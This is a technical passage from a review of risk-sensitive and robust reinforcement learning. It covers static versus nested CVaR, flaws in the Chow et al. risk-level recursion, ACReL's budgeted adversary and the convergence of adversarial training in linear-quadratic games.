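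Lesmana and Pun derived two training algorithms from this method, one similar to Q-learning and one similar to actor-critic, and examined them on a mean-variance portfolio problem. Earlier algorithms had similar aims, but it was unclear whether they reached an equilibrium. One handled hyperbolic discounting by using a heuristic to add foresight to a committed plan, and others followed gradients to local optima of variance-related objectives.

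Their criterion covers expectations and a nonlinear function of one expectation, which excludes CVaR. A small problem could still be solved backwards with CVaR, but each player would need the whole distribution of later returns instead of one or two averages. A portfolio is also a mild test of safety, since its risks are ordinary fluctuations rather than rare disasters.

### Which way suits a safety requirement

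The case for commitment is strongest when the requirement concerns the whole episode. If an operator has approved a mission because the average of its worst 65% of outcomes is acceptable, only the approved plan is certain to achieve that average. An agent committed to a plan can still respond to events if the plan includes the response, but the plan is weak against events that the model did not include. Lesmana and Pun argue that a plan fixed at the start gets worse as the environment departs from what the agent anticipated, especially over a long horizon, and that an agent acting for a person should keep its plan open to revision.

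Re-planning offers that openness and is easy to program, since the agent solves the same kind of problem at each step. But it undermines any assessment made at the start. An evaluator who inspects the agent's first plan finds no chance of losing 20 after the first step, yet the agent loses 20 in 8% of episodes. Lesmana and Pun set re-planning aside because its policies generally lack a clear interpretation and theoretical guarantees. Evaluators can partly make up for this by simulating the whole procedure, including the re-planning, instead of assessing the first plan.

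With a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agent has no reason to deviate later from the policy that the evaluator inspects. This makes the agent predictable, but not necessarily safe. The equilibrium can be worse than the committed plan, and without the option to pay, the predicting agent gambles exactly as the re-planning one does. Lesmana and Pun also note that the policy is robust only to changes in the agent's own evaluation, not to surprises from the environment. If the agent foresees that its designer will change α partway through, it has the same reason to pay to prevent the effects of that change as it had to pay to remove the lottery. A designer who chooses this approach should therefore check which options the agent can remove.

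Nested risk makes all three ways coincide. If the requirement is instead on the episode's total, the agent can re-plan and still keep to its original commitment, provided it remembers the right level of caution. When it reaches the lottery, it should use the level its original plan implied, 0.56, rather than its starting level of 0.65. It can then revise its model of the lottery any number of times, and if the model is unchanged, it still takes the safe action.

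## CVaR of the whole return and the order of play

Nested CVaR gives the opponent a new budget at every step, which makes planning easy but changes the objective. If a requirement applies to the whole episode, the opponent must have a single budget that covers every step. In 2015, Chow and colleagues worked out what such an opponent may do at each step and used the result to build a planning algorithm. Other researchers adopted the algorithm, but in 2023 Hau and colleagues showed that it can return the wrong policy. The equivalence between CVaR and the opponent still holds for any fixed policy. The error appears when the agent also has to choose its policy, because the algorithm lets the two players move in the wrong order.

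### One budget for the whole episode

Fix the agent's policy, so that only the transitions are random. The model gives each trajectory $\tau=(s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T)$ a probability $P(\tau)$, the product of its transition probabilities. At each step the opponent multiplies the probability of every possible next state by a factor $\delta_t$ of its choice. The new probabilities must still sum to one, and along every trajectory the factors must satisfy

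$$\delta_1\,\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\;\le\;\frac1\alpha .$$

The lowest expected return this opponent can cause is the static CVaR of the return at level α (Proposition 1 of Chow and colleagues, translated from costs to rewards).

The proof has two halves. First, suppose the opponent has chosen its factors. The new probability of a trajectory is $Q(\tau)=P(\tau)\,\delta_1\cdots\delta_T$, which is at most $P(\tau)/\alpha$. This is the CVaR opponent's cap on whole outcomes, so the expected return cannot fall below the CVaR. Second, take any distribution $Q$ over trajectories that respects the cap. The opponent can reproduce it one step at a time with the factors

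$$\delta_t=\frac{Q(s_t\mid s_0,\dots,s_{t-1})}{P(s_t\mid s_{t-1})}.$$

The product of the stepwise probability ratios along a trajectory is $Q(\tau)/P(\tau)$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. The stepwise opponent and the CVaR opponent can therefore reach the same distributions, so they have the same minimum.

The second half of the proposition requires the opponent to know what has already happened. Chow and colleagues write each factor as a function of the current and next states only, which is not always enough. Suppose the agent plays the lottery (10 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1) twice at α = 0.2, and the state before the second round does not record the result of the first. The static CVaR of the total is −10. If the opponent has to use the same factors in the second round whatever happened in the first, the best it can do is raise the first chance of loss to 0.5 and leave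 the second alone, which lowers the expected total only to 2. The proposition therefore holds if the opponent can see the whole history, or if the state records it.

### How the opponent spends and regains its budget

The risk level $y$ describes the opponent's remaining budget. It starts at α, and the opponent may multiply the probability of what follows by at most $1/y$. If the opponent multiplies a transition's probability by δ and the transition occurs, the level becomes $y\delta$. The opponent therefore uses up budget when δ is above 1 and gets some back when δ is below 1.

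Take two rounds of the lottery at α = 0.1 and an opponent that splits its effort evenly between them:

| First round | Chance in the model | Chance under the opponent | Factor | Level afterwards | Chance of loss in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 0.1 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Won | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 |

After a loss, the opponent has achieved most of its aim and has little budget left. After a win, it can multiply probabilities by up to 20, twice its original limit, and a factor of 10 is enough to make a loss certain the second time.

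The level can also be interpreted without the opponent, as the probability, given what has happened so far, that the episode will turn out to be among the worst fraction α. The factors average to 1 under the model's own probabilities, so the level stays at α on average (here $0.1\times0.55+0.9\times0.05=0.1$). At the end of an episode, it is 1 if the trajectory belongs entirely to the worst fraction, 0 if it lies outside, and in between if only part of its probability fits. The 0.56 in the previous section was such a level.

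### Planning with the risk level in the state

For a fixed policy, the CVaR at one step can be computed from CVaRs at the next, as long as the level changes along the way. Chow and colleagues took this decomposition from Pflug and Pichler and inserted a choice of action:

$$V(s,y)=\max_a\min_{\xi}\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $\xi(s')$ is the opponent's factor for next state $s'$. It must lie between 0 and $1/y$, and the new probabilities must sum to one. The equation differs from the one for nested CVaR only in the second argument of $V$, which carries the remaining budget forward.

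To act, the agent starts with $y=\alpha$ and takes the maximising action. The environment then draws the next state from its real probabilities, and the agent multiplies $y$ by the factor that the opponent in the equation would have used for that state. The agent computes $y$ from its own prediction of what the opponent would do, rather than observing it.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* sets up a turn-based game between the agent and the adversary. For the equation above, the agent moves in states of the form $(s,y)$. Its action leads to an intermediate state $(s,y,a)$, where the adversary sees the action and picks the factors. Chance then draws $s'$ from the altered probabilities, and the agent moves again in $(s',\,y\,\xi(s'))$. Both players can see the level because it is part of the state. ACReL trains a neural network to play an adversary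 with this kind of budget.

The same thesis shows that several policies can share the best CVaR, and gives an algorithm that picks the one with the highest average return. Ties arise easily because CVaR depends only on the worst fraction of returns. Once the level has fallen to zero, the agent's choices affect its CVaR only if they can lower the return enough to put it back in that fraction. An agent that optimises CVaR alone may therefore give up average return without improving its CVaR.

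The level can take any value between 0 and 1, so a computer can't store $V$ exactly. Chow and colleagues compute it at a few levels per state and interpolate the product $y\,V(s,y)$, because $y$ times the CVaR at level $y$ is piecewise linear when there are finitely many outcomes. Each update is then a linear program. Discounting makes the updates converge to a unique solution, and one run covers every starting level. The interpolation error shrinks as the levels get closer together. By Chow and colleagues' own inequality, the interpolated value lies at or below the true optimal cost, so any error is optimistic, although they call the value conservative.

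They tested the algorithm on a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move had a cost of 1, a collision had a cost of 40 and ended the mission, and 5% of moves went in a random direction. With 21 levels per state, the computation took about two hours. To test the policies against errors in the map, they shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability 0.5 and ran each policy 400 times in total across 20 such maps. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 runs and the policy for α = 0.11 failed in 5. The average cost of successful runs was 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy and 18.9 for the α = 0.11 policy.

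That is a large gain in safety for a small detour, although 20 maps is not many. Proposition 1 does not explain the gain, because an obstacle missing from the map makes a collision likely where the model gave it probability zero, and no multiplier can raise a probability of zero. The cautious policy probably did well because it kept its distance from all obstacles. Since the test measured failures by simulation, its result does not depend on whether the algorithm finds the optimal policy.

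### A two-state problem where the recursion goes wrong

In the counterexample of Hau and colleagues, α is 0.5 and an episode begins in one of two equally likely states. In the first, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, the agent has no choice and receives a reward of 10.

If the agent plans to play safe, half of all episodes return 0 and half return 10. The worst half are the zeros, so the CVaR is 0. If it plans to gamble, 20% of episodes return −50, 50% return 10 and 30% return 100. The worst half then consists of all the losses and 30 percentage points of the tens:

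$$\frac{0.2\times(-50)+0.3\times10}{0.5}=-14.$$

The best CVaR is therefore 0.

Now solve the problem with the recursion. The opponent first picks the probability $\zeta$ of the first state. With α = 0.5 it may double the original 0.5, so ζ can be anything from 0 to 1. The factor for the first state is $\zeta/0.5$, so the level there becomes $0.5\times\zeta/0.5=\zeta$. At that level the safe action is worth 0. The gamble is worth −50 if ζ is at most 0.4, and $100-60/\zeta$ otherwise. Including the 10 from the second state, the expected returns are:

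| Opponent's probability of the first state | Agent gambles | Agent plays safe | Agent picks the better action for this ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all ζ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The recursion takes its value from the last column. It lets the agent pick the better action separately for each ζ, and then lets the opponent choose the ζ with the lowest result. This gives a value of 4, which no policy can achieve.

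### Who knows how the budget was divided

For static CVaR, the agent must commit to one action for the first state before the opponent divides its budget. The opponent then sets ζ = 1 against the safe action and ζ = 0.4 against the gamble. In the recursion, the opponent must divide its budget between the start states before the agent acts, and the agent sees the division through the level. If the opponent puts its whole budget on the first state, it has none left to make the gamble go badly, and the agent gambles for an average of 40. Because the agent would reply this way, the opponent stops at ζ = 0.6.

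A real agent cannot make that threat, because when it reaches the first state, it knows only that it is there. The level in its memory is 0.6 because that is what it predicted, and it stays at 0.6 however badly the dice are actually loaded. The recursion gives the agent information that it would not have outside the calculation.

In the terms used earlier, the value is 4 when the opponent moves first and 0 when the agent moves first, and the difference is the saddle-point gap. Hau and colleagues trace the error to the step where Chow and colleagues swap the maximum over policies with the minimum over the opponent's factors. This swap can raise the value but never lower it, so the recursion's error is always optimistic, which is the wrong direction for a safety estimate. Unlike the interpolation error, it does not shrink as the levels get closer together.

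Nested CVaR and entropic risk don't have this problem, because their opponents have no budget to divide between states.

In the example, the opponent also leaves the agent indifferent between the gamble and the safe action. Both are worth 0 at level 0.6, so a tie-breaking rule or a rounding error determines which one the agent takes, and therefore whether its true CVaR is 0 or −14.

### Why randomising does not close the gap

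The two-by-two game in the first section had a gap too, and randomising closed it. Von Neumann's theorem guarantees this when, for any fixed move of the opponent, the payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs of its parts. CVaR does not average in this way. It is the supremum over $z$ of a quantity that, for each $z$, is linear in the distribution of the return. A supremum of linear functions is convex, so CVaR is convex in mixtures of outcomes. A policy that chooses at random between two others therefore scores at most the corresponding average of their scores, and so never beats the better of the two.

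Suppose the agent flips a biased coin, gambling with probability 0.1 and playing safe otherwise. If the opponent had to choose ζ without knowing how the coin fell, the expected return would be $0.1$ times the gamble column plus $0.9$ times the safe column, which is 4 for every ζ between 0.4 and 1 and more for smaller ζ. But the CVaR opponent reweights finished trajectories, which include the result of the coin flip, so it can choose ζ = 0.4 after a gamble, making the loss certain, and ζ = 1 after the safe action. The true CVaR of this randomised policy is −1.4. The order of play still matters here because the opponent, moving second, sees how the coin fell.

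The value of 4 belongs to a different game, in which the opponent represents errors in the model. The model's probabilities for the start state and the gamble's result may be wrong by at most a factor of two, but the errors cannot depend on the result of the agent's coin toss. An agent that gambles one time in ten is then guaranteed an average of at least 4, for the same reason that a coin toss helped the robot choose between two corridors. Whether randomising helps therefore depends on whether the designer is worried about a wrong model or about bad outcomes, even when the same caps describe both concerns.

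### How large the error can be

In the first example, the agent may still play safe by luck. Hau and colleagues give a second example in which the recursion's policy is wrong however it breaks ties. The two start states are again equally likely and α is 0.5, but the second state now yields 200. The first state has three actions: one that yields 0 for certain; a small gamble that yields −100 or 400 with equal probability; and a large gamble, whose published scores correspond to −600 with probability 0.25 and 600 with probability 0.75.

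The small gamble is best. The worst half of its episodes are the 25% that return −100 and another 25% that return 200, so its CVaR is 50. The other two actions both have a CVaR of 0. But the recursion gives a value of 100 and never picks the small gamble. Its opponent leaves the probabilities of the start states unchanged, which keeps the level in the first state at 0.5. At that level the small gamble is worth −100, because its worst half is a certain loss, while the safe action and the large gamble are both worth 0. The small gamble is best only when it is evaluated over the whole episode, because the 200 from the second state then makes up half of the tail.

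The damage has no upper limit. If the stakes of the large gamble rise from 600 to 2,000, the recursion's value stays at 100, but the true CVaR of taking the gamble is −350. Hau and colleagues show that similar errors can occur at any CVaR level strictly between 0 and 1. The affected work they list includes later planning algorithms, an application to motion planning for automated vehicles, and the Bayes-adaptive method from the first section that combines bad luck and bad models in one tail. They do not estimate how often the error changes a policy in practice, and they built both of their examples to produce it.

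### When the recursion evaluates a policy correctly

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to policy evaluation. They consider policies that, like the one from the recursion, choose an action based on the state and the current level. The CVaR evaluation gap is the difference between the value the recursion gives such a policy and the static CVaR of the behaviour the policy actually produces from a given starting level. The gap is never negative, because any factors the recursion's opponent uses also define a permitted reweighting of whole trajectories. It can be positive because some permitted reweightings cannot arise step by step against a policy that reacts to the level.

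To find out whether the gap is zero, take the worst reweighting of whole trajectories and try to assign a level to every point in every possible episode. The assignment must meet three consistency constraints:

- *Risk propagation.* The level starts at α, and at the end of each episode it equals α times that trajectory's factor.
- *State-level risk envelope.* The levels in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities in the model, average to the current level.
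- *Action-selection consistency.* At the assigned level, the policy chooses the action that the trajectory contains.

Godbout and Durand prove that the gap is zero exactly when some worst reweighting allows an assignment that meets all three.

They apply the test to the example with three actions. One policy that the recursion can return plays safe in the first state at levels up to 0.5 and takes the large gamble above that. Starting from α = 0.5, the recursion predicts a level of 0.5 in the first state, so the agent always plays safe there and its true CVaR is 0. The worst half of its episodes begin in the first state, each with a factor of 2, so the first two constraints require a level of 1 there. At level 1 the policy would gamble, but these trajectories contain the safe action, so no assignment satisfies all the constraints. The gap is 100, which is the difference between the recursion's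 value and the true CVaR.

A small change to the policy removes the gap. If the agent takes the small gamble at levels of 0.5 and above, and plays safe below, both scores are 50, the best possible CVaR. The recursion can therefore represent the optimal policy and evaluate it correctly, but it selects another policy whose score is inflated to 100. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every policy has a version without a gap, and how to detect a gap without first computing the true CVaR. They suggest comparing all the versions that behave identically from a given starting level. The recursion never scores any of them too low, so if at least one has no gap, the lowest score is correct.

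### One policy for every starting level

An attraction of the algorithm was that one run would give the best policy for every starting level. Godbout and Durand show that this is impossible in general, even with a better way of computing the policy. In the same example, the agent should play safe when α is below 0.375, take the small gamble from there up to 0.6875, and take the large gamble above that. Three starting levels lead to a conflict:

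| Starting level | Best action in the first state | Opponent's factor for that state | Level on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Safe | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Small gamble | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | Large gamble | 2/3 | 0.5 |

The agent arrives in the same state at the same level each time but needs a different action. The level is the share of the coming outcomes that belongs to the tail. It does not reflect how good the rest of the tail is, which depends on where the agent started. The result covers deterministic policies and episodes of fixed length, which is enough to rule out a general guarantee. Godbout and Durand conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each risk level they care about. An agent that remembered its starting level could also take each of the three actions when needed, but this is equivalent to having separate policies and does not close the saddle-point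 gap.

### What still works

The decomposition remains exact for evaluating a fixed policy. If the action depends only on the state, the third constraint rules nothing out. Hau and colleagues give a separate proof that also covers policies that use the history, provided that the opponent's hypothetical moves don't affect the action. One can therefore find the true CVaR of a policy computed with the faulty recursion by recording what it does after each history, fixing those actions, and evaluating it again.

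Value-at-risk has a similar decomposition that works for optimisation as well. If the first step leads to state $i$ with probability $p_i$, then

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[Z]=\sup_{\zeta}\Big\{\min_i \mathrm{VaR}_{\zeta_i}[Z\mid i]\;:\;\sum_i p_i\zeta_i\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

The levels $\zeta_i$ are now part of a maximisation, so the agent chooses them as well as its actions, and it makes no difference which it chooses first. Each level sets how much bad luck the agent will ignore in that state. For instance, in the first counterexample at α = 0.3, the agent ignores the 20% of episodes that end in a loss of 50, takes the gamble, and gets a VaR of 10.

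The problem is worse for EVaR than for CVaR. Hau and colleagues found that Ni and Lai's published decomposition gives wrong values even when the agent has no choices. With rewards of 0 and 1, equally likely, and α = 0.75, it gives 1/3, while the true EVaR is about 0.14. EVaR's budget limits the average logarithm of the opponent's factors, so a factor may exceed $1/\alpha$ on some trajectories if factors are lower on others. Ni and Lai's version also capped every factor at $1/\alpha$, which made the opponent too weak. Hau and colleagues derive a correct decomposition for fixed policies, but it also has a saddle-point gap when the agent optimises its policy.

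To find the policy with the best static CVaR, the agent can instead keep track of what it has earned. Chow and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott with showing in 2011 that a policy based on the state and the running total is optimal. The method starts from the supremum formula:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[Z^\pi]=\max_z\Big\{z-\tfrac1\alpha\min_\pi\mathbb E\big[\max(z-Z^\pi,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Here $Z^\pi$ is the return under policy π. The supremum formula has already replaced the opponent with its best reply, so what remains is a choice of target $z$ and a choice of policy. Both belong to the agent, and their order does not matter. For a given target, the agent minimises its expected shortfall. This is an ordinary planning problem if the state includes $w$, the amount the agent still has to earn to reach the target. Without discounting, and with $U_t(s,w)$ for the smallest expected shortfall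 from step $t$ onwards,

$$U_t(s,w)=\min_a\mathbb E\big[U_{t+1}(s',\,w-r)\big],\qquad U_T(s,w)=\max(w,0).$$

In the example with three actions at α = 0.5, a target of 200 gives the small gamble an expected shortfall of $0.25\times300=75$ and a score of $200-75/0.5=50$. At this target, the other two actions have an expected shortfall of 100 and a score of 0. No other target gives any action a score above 50, so the method finds the right action and value. In the first counterexample, it selects the safe action, with a value of 0.

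The remaining amount $w$ is also what a committed agent needs to remember to keep its later decisions consistent with the plan it made at the start.

The practical drawback is that the designer has to choose a range and a spacing for the running return in each new problem, because it can be any number, while a risk level always lies between 0 and 1. Godbout and Durand give this as the reason the risk-level method keeps its appeal. Since α does not appear in the equation for $U$, an agent that has computed $U$ for every $w$ can find the best target for any starting level with a one-dimensional search. Godbout and Durand describe the running-return method as limited to one starting level, but that description fits an algorithm that fixes the target in advance.

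## Training the agent and the opponent together

The planning methods described so far need known transition probabilities and few enough states to list. For larger problems, researchers train two neural networks, one to choose the agent's actions and one to play the opponent. Each network improves in small steps against the current version of the other, so a step that helps now may be wrong once the other has adapted.

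### Why two learners can circle

The two-by-two table in the first section already shows the difficulty. If the agent plays Top with probability $p$ and the opponent plays Left with probability $q$, the agent's expected reward is

$$4pq-2p-q+3=2.5+4\big(p-\tfrac14\big)\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

Apart from the constants this is $xy$, where $x$ and $y$ measure how far each player is from the saddle point. The agent changes $x$ to raise $xy$, and the opponent changes $y$ to lower it. Suppose that both take a gradient step of size $h$ at the same moment:

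$$x\leftarrow x+hy,\qquad y\leftarrow y-hx.$$

When the agent and the opponent update simultaneously with step size $h$, each step multiplies their squared distance from the saddle point by $1+h^2$. With $h=0.1$, a hundred steps increase the distance by 64%. If they take turns instead, with the opponent responding to the agent's new $x$, the quantity $x^2+hxy+y^2$ stays constant and the pair circles the saddle point forever. If the opponent takes two or three small steps for each step the agent takes, the loop changes shape but the pair still circles.

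The agent does better if the opponent finishes its reply before the agent moves again. Let the agent choose $x$ and the opponent choose $y$, both between −1 and 1. The opponent's best reply is −1 when $x$ is positive and 1 when $x$ is negative, so the agent earns $-|x|$, and its gradient steps bring $x$ to within one step of zero, its best choice. This is called Stackelberg training. The agent, as leader, learns slowly, and the opponent, as follower, learns fast enough to stay close to its best reply. However, the opponent keeps jumping between −1 and 1.

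*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) calls such a best reply "knife-edge" and smooths it with a quantal response equilibrium, in which players are more likely to make better moves but sometimes make worse ones. In the example, the opponent's average reply becomes $-\tanh(x/\tau)$, and the opponent is less precise when the temperature $\tau$ is higher. Both players then settle at zero if the steps are small enough.

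### The game that ACReL plays

ACReL, the 2021 algorithm of Godbout and colleagues, trains an opponent that has one budget for the whole episode. At each step, the agent sees its state and picks an action. The opponent sees the resulting probabilities of the next state and its remaining budget $\eta$. It multiplies each probability by a factor $\delta(s')$ of at most $\eta$, keeping the total at one. The simulator draws the next state from the altered probabilities, and the budget becomes

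$$\eta\leftarrow\frac{\eta}{\delta(s')}.$$

The opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. To get CVaR at the risk level α from the previous section, a designer starts the opponent's budget at $1/\alpha$.

The opponent spends and regains budget as in the previous section. Under the altered odds, the budget never rises on average, so the opponent can gain budget only by risking a loss.

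A network does not automatically respect the budget. Godbout and colleagues first rescale its output so that the probabilities sum to one. If the largest factor $\delta_{\max}$ is over budget, they pull every factor towards 1:

$$\tilde\delta(s')=1+\frac{\eta-1}{\delta_{\max}-1}\,\big(\delta(s')-1\big).$$

The largest factor then equals the budget, the probabilities still sum to one, and the order of the factors does not change.

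Both players learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move a policy. The agent is the leader, and the opponent gets two updates for each of the agent's. Godbout and colleagues chose two after also trying four and eight. The agent's gradient leaves out how the opponent will react to the agent's update, because calculating that reaction exactly takes a lot of computation.

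### What an approximate equilibrium guarantees

Training rarely ends exactly at an equilibrium. Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the agent's expected return under policy π against opponent ν, and let $V^*$ be the value at the saddle point. Trained players $\pi'$ and $\nu'$ form an ε-equilibrium if

$$V^*-\min_\nu J(\pi',\nu)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\max_\pi J(\pi,\nu')-V^*\le\varepsilon.$$

Godbout and colleagues prove that the CVaR of $\pi'$ is then within ε of the best. By the equivalence of Chow and colleagues, the lowest return that any opponent can inflict on $\pi'$ is the CVaR of $\pi'$, and $V^*$ is the best CVaR. The first inequality is therefore the result itself. The trained opponent $\nu'$ appears only in the second inequality, which is unnecessary for the proof.

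The same paper's claim that the order of moves makes no difference conflicts with the saddle-point gap. In the first counterexample of the previous section, an agent with deterministic policies gets 0 if it moves first and 4 if the opponent does. No saddle point exists, so $V^*$ can only mean the value when the agent moves first, and no opponent satisfies the second inequality with ε below 4.

Letting the agent randomise restores the saddle point, but the game's solution may no longer be the policy with the best CVaR. ACReL's opponent can change what happens after an action, but not the probability that the agent picks it. In the counterexample, the exact solution of ACReL's game is therefore to gamble one time in ten, although the safe action has a better CVaR. Godbout and Durand later restricted their analysis to deterministic policies, to separate the risk in the environment from the risk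 in the policy. ACReL's networks, however, randomise their actions, and training gives them a bonus for doing so. A designer could fix the game by letting the opponent also reweight the agent's random choices, using the same budget.

The max-min result still holds for any fixed class of deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. Unlike the agent in Chow and colleagues' planning algorithm, ACReL's agent never sees the budget, so it cannot react to how the opponent divided it. For each policy in the class, the opponent's best play therefore produces exactly the CVaR, as Godbout and Durand prove independently. The policy that does best against that play is then also the one with the best CVaR, and showing this doesn't require swapping the order of play. The best policy in the class may still be worse than one with memory, as Godbout and colleagues acknowledge.

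Their convergence theorem is much weaker. It assumes that rewards and transitions are smooth and convex, and concludes that the expected return is convex in the agent's policy and concave in the opponent's. But the agent maximises the return, so the return should be concave in the agent's policy and convex in the opponent's. Neither condition holds for neural policies, or even for simple tables of action probabilities, because the probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of choices made at different steps. Godbout and colleagues call the assumption restrictive but defend it as common in the field. Even the right curvature would not guarantee that the algorithm they ran converges. The payoff $xy$ has that curvature, yet with two opponent updates per agent update the policies still cycle without converging.

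### The lava gridworld

Godbout and colleagues tested ACReL on a small grid where the shortest path to the goal runs beside lava. The agent loses 0.035 per step and 1 for entering the lava, and earns 1 for reaching the goal. Episodes last at most 40 steps. The simulator replaces 10% of the agent's actions with random ones. Budgets of 1, 25 and 100 correspond to α = 1, 0.04 and 0.01. Each setting had ten random seeds and 5 million training steps.

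The comparison algorithm was IQN-CVaR, a form of distributional reinforcement learning. Its network estimates the quantiles of the return that follows each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest average over the lowest fraction α of those quantiles.

With both algorithms, the agent kept further from the lava as α fell. At α = 1 and 0.01 both were slightly more cautious than the reference paths, and at 0.04 ACReL came closer to them. A large share of the runs failed, however:

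| Runs out of ten that ended stuck at a wall | α = 1 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACReL, 5 million steps | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| IQN-CVaR, 5 million steps | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| IQN-CVaR, 10 million steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Godbout and colleagues write that both methods converge in the vast majority of runs, which is hard to reconcile with eight failures out of ten. They also leave out the runs that learned to walk straight into the lava. An agent that has hardly ever found the goal loses only 1.07 this way, but 1.4 by standing at a wall until time runs out. The table does not count these runs as failures because their policy earns more than waiting. Walking into the lava is surely a failure in a test of caution, so the true failure rates are higher.

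The likely cause is exploration, because the agent sees only its coordinates and has to reach the goal by chance before it can learn to seek it. Failures at α = 1, where the opponent can do nothing, fit this explanation. Godbout and colleagues suggest that IQN-CVaR may also fail because it lacks a convergence guarantee, but ACReL's guarantee doesn't apply to the networks they trained. In a 2022 talk about a version with 5% random moves, they again reported unstable training.

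The opponent was most active at the start of an episode, because the agent starts close to the lava. Sometimes it used its whole budget then, and either won at once or had no influence on the rest of the episode. With a larger budget, it learned to wait. In the open part of the grid, it lowered the chance of a random move below 10%, which helped the agent but rebuilt the budget. It then used that budget when the agent had to pass near the lava again to reach the goal. An opponent with a fresh limit at every step would have no reason to wait.

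The reference paths are less certain to be optimal than Godbout and colleagues claimed. They computed the paths by policy iteration with the method of Chow and colleagues, and two years later Hau and colleagues showed that this method can choose the wrong policy. The paths may well be right on this grid, and checking them exactly would take little computation. Every step before the episode ends carries the same penalty, so the number of steps taken determines the running return. The running-return method from the previous section therefore needs to track only the agent's position, the step count and the target.

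### Forces instead of probabilities

ACReL's opponent is unusual because it changes probabilities. Most trained opponents follow robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. In RARL, the opponent applies forces to a simulated robot, and the two players take turns learning while the other stays fixed. Morimoto and Doya had already used an opponent to represent modelling error in 2005, in work that grew out of H-infinity control. Pinto and colleagues motivated their game with CVaR, but Godbout and colleagues point out that no formula connects the permitted size of a force with a level α.

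Action-robust reinforcement learning is a later variant in which the opponent can only disturb or replace the agent's action. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), this variant is better suited to errors in carrying out actions than to lasting errors in the model of the dynamics, such as underestimating a robot's weight.

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, examined RARL's alternating updates on linear systems with quadratic costs, where they could calculate what goes wrong. In their one-dimensional example, the agent chooses a number $K$ and the opponent a number $L$, and at each step the state $x$ gets multiplied by

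$$m=2.7+0.45K+0.15L.$$

The system is stable if $m$ lies between −1 and 1. The agent minimises the sum of $(1+K^2-2.07L^2)\,x^2$ over all steps, where the $-2.07L^2x^2$ term penalises the opponent for disturbing the system.

Suppose training starts at $K=-4.6$ with no disturbance. Then $m=0.63$, so the system is stable. But an opponent that trains against this controller keeps raising $L$, which pushes $m$ toward 1 and makes the agent's cost grow without limit. The opponent has no best reply because the penalty on the disturbance is too low for this controller. In the vehicle example, the exponential cost became infinite for the same reason.

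The agent can cause the same failure. At $K=-6.6$ the opponent does have a best reply, $L\approx-2.56$, and the system stays stable. But if that opponent is then held fixed while the agent trains for a long time, the agent moves towards a controller that lets the system become unstable. Against this opponent, the cost per step is about $(K^2-12.6)\,x^2$, which is negative when $K$ is between −3.5 and 0. In that range, the penalty on the opponent's actions, which is subtracted from the agent's costs, exceeds those costs, so the agent can lower its total cost by letting $x$ grow.

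Zhang and colleagues avoid both failures with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the opponent trains until it reaches its best reply. In the outer loop, the agent takes one small step. They also require a robustly stabilising starting controller, which keeps the system stable and the cost finite even against the worst disturbance. If the steps are small enough, every later controller is robustly stabilising too, and the agent converges to the Nash equilibrium with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ after $N$ steps. The proof assumes exact gradients and no randomness after the starting state. In simulations from such a start, simpler schedules, including simultaneous updates, often worked, but some schedules with several opponent steps per agent step did not.

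Zhang and colleagues find a suitable starting controller by taking any stabilising controller and reducing its H-infinity norm, which measures how strongly the system amplifies disturbances, until it is below 1. Adversarial training can then begin. In the example, training from $K=-4.6$ had failed, but it succeeded with this step added.

### A convergence proof for the entropic game

A year later, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL*, used a nested method for exponential utility itself. The exponential makes a direct policy gradient awkward, so they turned the problem into its equivalent zero-sum game. Their algorithm is a nested natural actor-critic, where "natural" means that it measures step size by the change in the policy rather than in its parameters. It learns from samples, without a model of the system, and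 converges to the game's Nash equilibrium at a sublinear rate (the error shrinks more slowly than by a constant factor per step).

The proof requires linear dynamics, quadratic costs and the nested order of updates. These conditions matter because even this game is neither convex for one player nor concave for the other, as Wu (2023) stresses in *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence*, so proofs of global convergence rely on special structure instead. In the 2020 analysis, for example, every point where both gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, which is not true in general of a game between two neural networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) notes that convergence analyses of the nested algorithms it reviews covered only the ideal case without noise.

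### How fast and how strong the opponent should be

Stackelberg training needs a fast opponent, but *Taming the Adversary* reports that in RARL the opponent can converge faster than the agent, which produces overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. The linear example explains this difference, since a fast opponent helps if the agent can already withstand it but makes training fail otherwise. A network with random initial weights usually can't withstand a fast opponent, so researchers have added stability conditions from control theory, which require extra tuning and computation, or have made the opponent weaker early in training.

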